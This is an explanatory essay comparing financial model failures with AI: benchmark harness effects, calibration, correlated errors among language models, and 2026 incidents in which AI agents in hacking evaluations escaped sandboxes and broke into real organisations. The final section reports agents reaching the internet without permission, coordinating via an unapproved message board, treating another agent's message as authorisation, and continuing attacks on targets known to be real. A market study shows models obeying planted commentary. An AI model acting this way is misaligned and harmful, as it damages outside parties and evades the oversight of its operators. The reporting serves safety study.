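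TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. OpenAI had already shown how much the harness matters. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running Sol with similar memory settings, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the resulting score as 38.3%.

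| Model | Standard harness | With the developer's memory settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Comparing scores within either column gives a fair idea of progress, but comparing the top left with the bottom right mixes the effects of a better model and a better memory. The 99.9% is still a real result. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that are available to every customer and weren't developed for the games. Someone deciding whether to use Astra might well care more about the second column. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

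The gap also weakens the early evidence that AI models could not handle unfamiliar tasks. Some of Sol's failures happened because the test setup discarded its reasoning after each action, and a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly.

### How unfamiliar the games still were

By September the games were less unfamiliar than they had been in March. ARC Prize scored Astra on a partly private set, so the model had probably not seen those exact games. But the format had been public for six months, so a new game was a bit like a new loan in a familiar economy. A developer could have trained a model on similar puzzles, and the ARC-AGI-3 paper warns that training data had grown to target earlier versions of the benchmark.

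One independent test suggests that familiarity with a task affects performance. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 was well ahead of Anthropic's Fable models on ARC-AGI-3, where they scored around 20%, but it only tied with Fable 5 on Witness. In a Witness game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, but he can't see what data Anthropic used, and a single game is weak evidence.

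An earlier test with Duke University found a much larger drop in performance. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness hand-built for it, but zero on an unfamiliar game. The human-designed strategy failed to transfer, much as a loan-default model fitted to one period's lending failed on the next period's.

Despite these doubts, Astra's results suggest that AI models don't always fail outside their training data. In the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The score also doesn't measure confidence, so it can't show whether a model gave any sign when it was losing.

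### A ten-question example of calibration error

To measure confidence, researchers ask a model for an answer and for the probability that the answer is right. They then group the answers by stated confidence and compare each group with its results. Suppose a model answers ten questions:

| Stated confidence | Questions | Right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 2 (40%) | 50 points |
| 60% | 5 | 3 (60%) | 0 points |

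The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of questions, which is 25 points here. Another version takes the square root of the average squared gap, so that large gaps count for more. It gives √((50² + 0²)/2), or about 35 points. Underconfidence and overconfidence count equally in both versions.

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over individual answers, where p is the stated probability that an answer is right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The ten answers above score 0.365, while stating 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so this model's stated probabilities were worse than an uninformative guess.

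### Confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) contains 2,500 very hard questions from experts in over a hundred subjects. One is about how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The eight models in the main results answered between 2.7% and 13.4% of the questions correctly, with root-mean-square calibration errors between 73 and 89 percentage points.

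The exam excluded questions that leading models could answer, which exaggerates these errors. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 200 wrong. On an exam made up of only those 200, the model would have 80% confidence and no right answers, a calibration error of 80 percentage points. The filter was not that strict for every model in the results, but it must account for part of the overconfidence.

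Later models, which were not used to filter the questions, have smaller calibration errors on them. A wiki article, also called *Humanity's Last Exam*, reproduces figures that Scale AI, a co-organiser of the exam, published in February 2026. For comparison, the last column below shows the error a model with the same accuracy would have if it claimed 100% confidence in every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
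|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2025 paper) | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| o3-mini (2025 paper, text questions only) | 13.4% | 80 | 87 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 54 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a much smaller calibration error than GPT-4o, but almost all of the improvement came from answering more questions correctly. It was still nearly as overconfident as its accuracy allowed. GPT-5 Pro and Opus 4.6 had made more progress in distinguishing questions they could answer from those they couldn't. Progress has also been uneven, since a leaderboard from the previous August, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), already included a model with an error of only 34.

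Mistakes in the exam also explain some of the error, because they made some confident answers count as wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 40% to 48% and cut its calibration error from 56 to 49. On the corrected questions alone, its calibration error fell from 74 to 45.

Accuracy has risen further since then, and by August 2026 Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page with 55.5%. Other tests give better evidence of the newest models' calibration. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. Its confidence averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of the answers were right, so it made roughly nine times as many errors as its confidence implied. Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version of the test and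 mildly overconfident on the version with buried evidence.

*Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) found a similar split on a more ordinary task, extracting facts from police reports of car crashes. One leading model overstated how common the facts were. Another model had a calibration error of 0.0027 on the same reports, on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly a tenth of the first model's. Language models are therefore not inevitably overconfident, but good calibration in one model is little evidence of good calibration in another.

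### Problems that nobody had solved

Exam questions have known answers, and a model's training data may include something close to them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using open conjectures, mathematical statements that nobody had yet proved or disproved. In August 2026 they had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, with a probability for each. Instances of the same model then worked on the conjectures until 1 September, using web search and software for calculations.

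The researchers removed 13 entries, mostly because someone had already solved the problem or because the statement was faulty. The model's stated chance of success on the remaining 87 averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10.3%. The Brier score was 0.351, again worse than stating 50% every time.

The nine solutions are impressive as mathematics. The model also solved problems more often when it had rated them highly. It solved 2 of the 42 problems it had rated at 50–59%, and 3 of the 8 it had rated at 80–89%. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher rating than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. Upstart's executives defended their lending model the same way, saying it ranked borrowers well even when the overall default level was far from its estimate.

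Khaitan and colleagues found that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction, which turns one problem into another, for a full proof. Selection may have added to the gap, as it did with Zillow's purchases. If the model's estimates are too high for some conjectures and too low for others, the conjectures it rates above 50% will include a disproportionate share of the overestimates. The result is just as relevant to a mathematician who wants the model to suggest problems, because those suggestions come from the same selection.

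A user could correct for the bias by dividing each stated probability by six. This is in effect an overlay, and it could fail in the same way. The factor of six comes from one model, one branch of mathematics and a list of problems that share some of their methods, so it could be badly wrong for the next list.

### Questions with no available answer

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, including 50 that a model could not answer without having been there. One was about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. With four options, a model that recognises that it is guessing should state 25%.

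When the stronger models had to guess among four options, they stated roughly 25% confidence. This was slightly underconfident, because they guessed right more often than that. The serious overconfidence was on questions that looked answerable, such as one asking for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book. Over the whole test, the two best models had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. But five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score from picking at random and stating 25% each time.

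Admitting low confidence is different from declining to answer. The test required a choice, and most refusals in the word questions were about copyright. *AbstentionBench*, a 2025 study cited by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, tested whether models decline questions that have no answer. It found that training models to reason at length can make them worse at declining.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, blames the way developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and declining earns none, so guessing pays even when p is 1%. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs k points. Guessing then pays only if:

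p − k(1 − p) > 0, which means p > k/(1 + k)

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and declining to answer earns 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight leading tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. It also says that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones.

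This argument explains why a model guesses, but it is weaker at explaining why the model reports 98% confidence in its guess. A model could answer every question and report its true confidence, say 20%, in the doubtful answers without lowering its accuracy score. Kalai and colleagues make a related point about measurement, that a model could give only false answers and still have a calibration error of zero if it stated 0% confidence each time. Scale AI reports calibration errors but ranks models by accuracy, so reducing calibration error doesn't improve a model's rank. The rating agencies had cruder incentives, but they too earned more from a confident answer than from admitting doubt.

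### Hard questions and changed conditions

A model can fail because a question is hard or because the world has changed since its training. A model that gives the wrong number of tendons in a hummingbird's tail lacks knowledge, but that number hasn't changed since training. The subprime default models, by contrast, failed on ordinary credit scores because conditions had changed.

Suppose someone asks an AI model how to claim a tax relief that the government abolished last month. The question looks routine, and the training data support one clear answer, which is now wrong. Unless the model searches for recent information, it has no basis for being less confident than it would have been a year earlier. A model could be well calibrated on a hard exam and still give the old answer with 99% confidence, because the exam doesn't test how the model handles facts that have changed since training.

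The direct test is to ask models about events after their training data end and compare their stated probabilities with what happened. The kiosk question does this on a very small scale. Opus 4.6 was already in use in February 2026, so it can't have learned from its training what the kiosk looked like in April. But it's obvious from the kiosk question that the model can't know the answer, which isn't true of the tax question. The model couldn't recall solutions to the open conjectures because none had been published, but the rules of mathematics hadn't changed. So neither test shows what happens to a model's confidence when the answer to a familiar question changes, the kind of change that did the most damage to credit models.

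The financial pattern fits performance least well. Astra could try an action in an unfamiliar game and use the result to revise its hypothesis about the rules before committing to a plan, whereas the French bank's fraud detector had no way to find out what had changed in the pandemic. Experimenting like this probably helps in any setting where it takes few resources and the result comes quickly. It would have helped a mortgage lender much less in 2006, because it took up to two years to find out whether the borrower on a trial loan would default.

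## Correlated errors among language models

Someone who doubts an AI model's answer can ask a model from another company the same question. If the two models agree, the answer looks safer, but their agreement is weaker evidence the more often they make the same mistakes. The correlation ρ in the formula for averaging errors represents this tendency to err together. Researchers can estimate it better for language models than anyone could for the rating agencies or the quant funds, because hundreds of models have answered the same exam questions in public.

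### How often two models pick the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards, one run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option among the questions both got wrong. They used only these questions because two good models agree on most questions by being right.

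If two models both answer a four-option question wrong, and each picks at random from the three wrong options, they will match a third of the time. Most questions on the Hugging Face leaderboard have ten options, so chance matches are much rarer there.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Matching wrong answers, by chance | Matching wrong answers, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
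| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |

Nearly all pairs matched more often than chance would predict. Some of the closest pairs had an obvious reason to match, such as two Meta models, one built on the other. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A customer who bought both to get a second opinion would have gained almost nothing from the second model.

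In the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised the match rate by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. More accurate models also matched more often. According to the HELM regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies match on about 60% of their shared errors, and two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate match on about 74%. The corresponding rise on Hugging Face is only from 40% to 45%.

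The chance rates in the table are probably too low, because wrong options aren't equally tempting. Exam writers often include the result of a common mistake as an option, and two people who had never met could both choose it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

Faulty answer keys also inflate the measured agreement between models, especially more accurate ones. Suppose an exam has four options per question and the key is wrong on 2% of questions. If two models make independent errors and each answers 60% of questions correctly, they will give the same answer on 35% of the questions that both are marked wrong on. If each answers 90% correctly, the figure is 68%, because most of their shared errors are correct answers that the key marks wrong. Errors in the key had a similar effect on the calibration results for Humanity's Last Exam. Faulty keys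 could therefore explain part of the rise in agreement with accuracy, though not much of it among models that still miss many questions.

### Allowing for the agreement that accuracy produces

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that covers all the questions and subtracts the agreement to be expected from accuracy alone:

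κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A language model gives each option a probability, so the observed agreement is the chance that two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. For the chance agreement, suppose the models give the right option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, and each question has m options. Two unrelated models would then agree with probability:

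p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(m − 1)

With four options and p₁ = p₂ = 0.8, the expected chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.013, or about 65%. κ is 0 for a pair of models that agrees 65% of the time and 1 for a pair that always agrees.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. This excludes pairs in which a developer trained one of its own models on the output of another. The more accurate models had higher κ on both exams and in the individual subjects within them.

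Even this correction assumes that a model is equally likely to be right on every question, but some questions are easy for every model. Suppose two unrelated models always get half the questions right and give the right answer a 60% probability on the other half. Each still averages 80% accuracy, but they agree about 71% of the time, so κ comes out at 0.15 although they share no flaw. Goel and colleagues checked whether difficulty could explain their trend and found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. They also chose exams that the best models had not yet mastered, which limits the effect of faulty answer keys.

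The trend is therefore probably real, but its cause is unclear. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and an unconventional architecture called Mamba did not seem to add much diversity. Both studies used multiple-choice questions with fixed answers, and neither measured whether models' errors become more alike when conditions change, which is when shared errors did the most harm in credit models.

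### When one model marks another's work

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers, since people can't read them all. Errors the models share distort the grades. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the grader would get 80 right if it answered them itself. The grader is wrong on 5 of the questions the first model got right, so it marks those answers wrong. Both models are wrong on another 15 questions. If they gave the same wrong answer to 5 of them, as expected by chance with four answer options, the grader marks those 5 as right and the total is 60, which happens to be correct. If they gave the same wrong answer to 9, the total is 64, which is 4 too high.

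Kim and colleagues found that when language models graded other models, they gave too much credit to those less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model only 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Across nine graders, models more similar to the grader got higher marks, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A company that replaces its human reviewers with a second AI model may therefore miss many of the errors it most needs the reviewer to catch.

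But agreement between models is not always bad. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well applicants' CVs fitted various jobs, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been poor candidates, though, and if all the firms ranked applicants perfectly, they would all reject the same 75%. In a second simulation, firms hired the best applicants most reliably when they used the newest model from each AI company, even though those models agreed with each other more than randomly chosen models did.

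Errors are also hard to measure when the right answer is a matter of opinion. In the CV test, an error was the difference between a model's rating and the researchers' rating. If a researcher was too harsh on one applicant, every model seemed too generous. Two models with unrelated errors would show a correlation of 0.5 if the researchers' errors were as large as the models'. The reported correlation of around 0.65 for models of average accuracy therefore can't all come from the models.

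### Seven models and a share price

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studies the question in markets rather than exams. Andrew Lo, one of the researchers, had previously investigated the quant funds' losses of August 2007.

Researchers gave seven language models 64 descriptions of a share, varying the gap between its price and fair value, its recent price movement, its volatility and analysts' opinions of it. Each model decided how much to buy or sell. For each model, the researchers fitted a line relating its trades to the gap between price and fair value. They treated the part of each trade that the line didn't explain as "non-corrective", meaning that it did not respond to the mispricing.

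Across the 21 possible pairs of the seven models, the non-corrective parts were more strongly correlated in pairs with higher average capability. Average capability and a shared developer together explained 47% or 58% of the variation between pairs, depending on which of two general benchmarks measured capability. Sharing a developer made no significant difference.

The variance of one model's non-corrective trading was 0.021. Averaging over more models can't reduce it below 0.010, so ρ is about 0.48. With seven models the variance is 0.010 + 0.011/7, or about 0.0116. Adding a thousand more models of the same sort would reduce that by only about 14%.

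These results are weaker evidence of correlated *errors* than they look, because the line removes only the response to the price gap. If two models both buy more when analysts are optimistic, that counts as correlated non-corrective behaviour, even though it may be sensible. Ross and colleagues accept that such trades can be well reasoned.

The correlation would also rise with capability simply because small models tend to answer erratically, and random variation hides whatever they have in common with other models. If half the variance in a weak model's trades is random, a true correlation of 0.6 with a consistent model shows up as 0.42. The researchers reduced this effect by averaging answers, though they used only five per description. For the market, it hardly matters why capable models are more alike. Erratic trades cancel out, so a market of consistent traders would have less protection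 from a shared mistake.

The sample also shows less than the statistics suggest. The reported significance levels assume that the 21 pairs are independent, but each model appears in six of them, so the effective sample is closer to seven, and one unusual model affects more than a quarter of the data. An appendix lists eight models for these experiments, two from each of four companies, so only three pairs among the seven models used could have shared a developer. That is far too few to conclude that the developer doesn't matter, and Kim and colleagues found that it did in a sample of 349 models. Most of the eight were also small or fairly old, and none was close to the leading systems of autumn 2026.

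### Sound information and false commentary

Ross and colleagues also built an artificial market with one share. Its fair value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to $90 after two thirds. Some traders were copies of a language model, which saw an estimate of fair value, and the rest traded at random. The price moved with net demand:

new price = old price + δ × (shares bought − shares sold) / number of traders

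Suppose δ is 0.2, an invented value, and the price is $100 when fair value is $120. If each trader buys 1.5 shares for every dollar of the gap, the price rises by $6 in the first round, which closes 30% of the gap. If each buys 1.15 shares per dollar, the price rises by $4.60.

With sound information, the price stayed closer to fair value as language models replaced random traders. The models all acted the same way, which helped in this setting because they were acting correctly.

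The researchers then showed every trader eight pieces of commentary in each round, all claiming that the displayed estimate of fair value was 25 to 30% too high. In a market of only language models, the average gap between price and fair value rose to five to seven times the gap in a market of random traders.

| Model | Shares traded per dollar of gap | Average pricing error, sound information | Trades in the right direction, false commentary |
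|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 (Flash Lite, then Flash) | 1.51 | $1.33 | 68% |

Sonnet scored highest of these models on the general benchmarks and did worst in both experiments, which fits the paper's title. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and when the information was sound, the ranking seems to reflect only how boldly each model traded. The researchers ran each condition five times in the first experiment and three times in the second.

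Besides misleading the traders, the commentary told them to use the lower estimate. When fair value was $120, a trader who obeyed would have used an estimate of about $92 to $96, and so would have sold at $100 instead of buying. If every trader obeyed completely, the price would settle about $24 to $28 too low. Because a large pricing error follows almost automatically from the instruction, the interesting result is how often the models followed it. They had no independent way to tell which source to believe. Ross and colleagues did not run the test on people, who might also give in after reading the same claim eight times a round.

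The experiment also does not show that different models would fail together, because every language-model trader in a given run was a copy of the same model and read the same commentary. Ross and colleagues argue mathematically that mixing models would not remove errors caused by shared information. That is plausible, and the financial record supports it. The 2020 reporting rule gave American lenders the same blind spot whatever model they used. Testing their argument would require a market with several models, in which only some traders see the false commentary.

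### Why copies of one model can disagree

In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that language models behaved much less uniformly. The models acted as investors in a fund and had to decide whether to withdraw their money. If too many withdrew, the fund would fail and those who stayed might get nothing.

Some of the investors were Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error and are related to the software used in automated trading. All of them withdrew, even when the fund's investments were sound. The researchers attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too.

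For example, suppose withdrawing always pays 1, while staying pays 1.5 nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time. Staying is better, because it pays 1.35 on average. After each round in which it stays, the program moves its estimate of the value of staying halfway towards the latest result. If the estimate is 1.5 and the fund then fails, the estimate drops to 0.75. That is less than 1, so the program withdraws from then on. Unless it experiments with staying again, it gets no new results that could correct the estimate. Any number of such programs will sooner or later make the same mistake, without sharing data or copying one another.

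The language models never withdrew when the fund was sound. When its investments were middling, some withdrew and others stayed, although all had the same instructions. Economic theory gives no single answer in that range, because the best choice is whatever the others choose. The models' written reasoning contained different guesses about what the others would do.

Giving each language model different, slightly inaccurate information about the fund made their guesses more alike, and they then took the same action. Each model's information gave some evidence for one guess over the other, and most of that evidence supported the same guess.

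Unlike the other experiments, research at the Federal Reserve compared language models with human traders. It found that the models herded less, where herding means copying others' trades instead of relying on one's own information.

These findings are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the experiments involved different tasks. Ross and colleagues displayed a fair value, so which way to trade was obvious, and copies of a model agreed on it. Commentary disputing that value undermined every trader's main source at once. In the middle range of the fund experiment, nothing made the right choice clear, so even identical models chose differently. The herding research studied imitation, but traders who never look at each other can still make the same mistake if they all read the same false report. Correlation depends on the question and the information as well as on the models, so how often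 two models agree on exam questions is a poor guide to how they would behave in a bank run.

In the fund experiment, two kinds of AI program with the same goal produced opposite problems in the same situation. A regulator who knows only that investors use AI therefore can't tell whether to expect a mass rush or uncoordinated behavior.

### Faults that more copies can't dilute

Companies often guard against failure by keeping spares. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that this doesn't work for AI agents built on the same underlying model, because the spares have the same fault. Both economists work in the Federal Reserve system, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

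The formula banks use for expected loan losses can be adapted to AI agents. An agent's expected harm is the probability that it does something harmful, times the severity of the harm, times how far it spreads. For a single agent, this is much like the calculation for a loan. Problems arise when there are many agents. In a simplified example with invented figures, every agent has a 1% chance of failing in a given month. In one version, the failures are independent. In the other, half of that 1% comes from a fault in the shared model that makes all the agents fail together.

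| Number of agents | Share failing in the worst 1% of months, independent faults | Share failing in the worst 1% of months, half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 1.3% | 50% |

The average number of failures is the same in both columns. Adding agents makes the bad months much milder if the faults are independent, but hardly changes them if half the risk is shared.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that when the harm is irreversible, monitoring can't remove this risk and only measures taken beforehand can, such as limiting dependence on any one model. Their claim about monitoring depends on their explicit assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. That assumption holds for a payment that clears in a millisecond but not for one that waits for an employee's approval. The paper also uses illustrative figures, so it shows what would happen if shared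 faults were common but doesn't measure how common they are.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, disputes the remedy. He simulates a stock market in which AI agents manage money for many clients, and calculates how many independent opinions those agents amount to:

effective number = 1 / [(1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)H)]

Here h is the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from each client's own circumstances, ρ is the correlation between different companies' models, and H measures how concentrated the suppliers are. H ranges from near 0 for many equal suppliers to 1 for a monopoly. Kohli sets h at 0.4 and ρ at 0.48.

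| Suppliers | H | Effective number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbots, September 2026 | 0.66 | 2.0 |
| Business customers, 2025 | 0.28 | 2.7 |
| Countless equal suppliers | 0 | 3.5 |

Breaking up the chatbot market completely would add the equivalent of only one and a half independent opinions, because the models are so alike. In the full simulation, it would also do nothing to prevent a general sell-off. The agents' opinions mostly led them to move money between shares, which can cause crowding in particular shares but leaves the overall market level about the same.

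The sell-offs came from automatic safety rules that cut a client's holdings when volatility rose or losses passed a limit. The quant funds had sold under similar limits in August 2007. Together, giving agents different limits, spreading their sales over several days and capping their share of trading reduced the largest sell-offs by 63%. Spreading clients over more suppliers made these sell-offs 0.2% larger.

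Supplier diversity still limited the damage if someone compromised a supplier, which was about 5.7 times as large at the current concentration as in a diversified market. Nagaraj and Lee worry about this kind of shared fault, so the two papers differ less on the facts than on which disaster to prepare for. Kohli is a single independent researcher, and his results depend on how he assumes agents form opinions. If a shared false belief made every agent want to hold cash, as the commentary made Ross's traders want to sell, supplier concentration might matter much more for the whole market.

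### How much banks share

The International AI Safety Report 2026 also discusses the danger of relying on a few models, but there is little public evidence about how much financial firms do so. Kohli's figures are for AI customers in general. One supplier accounted for about 80% of chatbot use worldwide in September 2026, and three took 88% of business spending the year before. Banks may differ from both chatbot users and businesses as a whole.

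The European Central Bank has become more definite on the subject. In *The rise of artificial intelligence*, a chapter in an ECB report, Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) warned of herding and of firms too big to fail *if* AI use became widespread and suppliers were concentrated. In November 2026 the ECB published a paper on AI in finance and the wider economy. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the paper describes a growing reliance on a small number of suppliers and finds that firms can face shared risks even if they use AI for different tasks. About 20% of EU companies of all kinds used some form of AI in 2025, up from roughly 13.5% a year earlier, but the article gives no figure for how many banks depend on the same supplier.

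Banks that share a model supplier risk losing service together and making related mistakes, and these two risks are easy to confuse. If a supplier's computers fail, a bank that uses its model to detect fraud and another that uses it to assess borrowers both lose the service at the same time. When the service is working, their mistakes would not necessarily be related, since the tasks have little in common. Two banks that assess borrowers with models from different companies would not both lose service when one supplier fails, but the exam results suggest they might well turn down some of the same good customers.

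The available numbers on the first risk cover technology suppliers in general. CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026) reports an ECB finding that around a fifth of cyber incidents at euro zone banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026 began at outside suppliers. The ECB also saw an advantage in large suppliers, which often have access to the most capable AI models for defending against attacks. A bank that left them to diversify could become easier to hack.

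Measuring the second risk would not be very expensive. Kim and colleagues point out that leaderboards already hold the data needed to track which models make the same mistakes. A supervisor could also give the same thousand past loan applications to every bank's system and check the answers against whether the borrowers repaid. The supervisor would first have to know which model each bank's software uses. A bank that buys fraud detection from one firm and credit assessment from another may not know that both firms rent the same model. The ECB paper calls for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical suppliers.

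## Human intervention in the AI agent incidents of 2026

People can limit the damage from a fault shared by many AI systems if they notice it and stop the systems in time. AI developers had to do this in 2026, when their own agents broke into the computers of outside organisations. The break-ins happened during tests of the agents' hacking skills, which developers run to learn how dangerous a model could be. Testers switch off some safeguards for these tests and rely on a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from other systems. In several tests, agents looking for a way to complete their task reached the internet and attacked real systems.

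### From the first warning to the restart

The most serious case involved Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The dates up to 25 July come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published the same day.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unapproved message board and reaching the internet without permission |
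| 27 June | A security alert leads on-call staff to similar activity, and they advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents put an internal service out of action; staff take it offline, fix the faults they know about and restart the tests |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
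| 19–20 July | After a new alert, OpenAI stops the tests and connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run |

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on the latest models meant for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the unreleased model Astra was a very capable hacker. The largest run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that some smaller runs were still waiting on 1 September.

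Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days, closed the flaws and replaced the stolen credentials. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters did not distinguish responders from attackers and blocked the requests because they contained attack code. The staff then ran a freely available model on their own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

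### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI's staff could have intervened well before the attack. On 27 June, two weeks before it began, they traced the alert to agents that were passing messages through an internal service, but let the test continue. They did intervene in early July, but the managers in charge didn't realise what the message board meant. They treated the outage as a security fault and repaired it. The agents were back on the internet the day after the tests resumed. Banks reacted similarly in 2005, when the standard CDO model failed for a few weeks and they kept using it afterwards.

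The test made trouble more likely because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. They were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. A person could have removed these tasks beforehand or given the agents a way to stop without failing.

A few agents held back. Some refused to take part, and one paused because Hugging Face was outside its assignment. It carried on after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. It took this message for authorisation, although no person had approved anything.

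### A shared contractor and a misconfigured test

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, its Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April, so nobody had noticed them for about three months. The two organisations Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

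The instructions had falsely told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. One model, Mythos 5, initially reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that the setting was staged, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Its training data presumably ended earlier, so the correct date looked like a mistake. This resembles the confident errors of the financial models, although Mythos 5 gave no probability that could be scored. The malicious software it published ran on 15 real systems.

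An older model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real and continued anyway, while a newer test model stopped by itself. Anthropic warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

All three incidents happened in a test environment run by Irregular, a security firm that several leading developers hire. In a statement, OpenAI (2026) also names Irregular and describes a similar break-in. Google confirmed to journalists that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). The evidence used here for Meta is press reporting, including Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

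Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all the disclosures to a single test scenario. The firm had invented a company whose name happened to match a real internet domain, and the test machines had internet access by mistake. Models from several developers attacked the real site. But Anthropic describes three scenarios, only one of which involved a matching name, and two of Gemini's break-ins started from login details it had found online. The unintended internet access is therefore a more likely common cause than the name.

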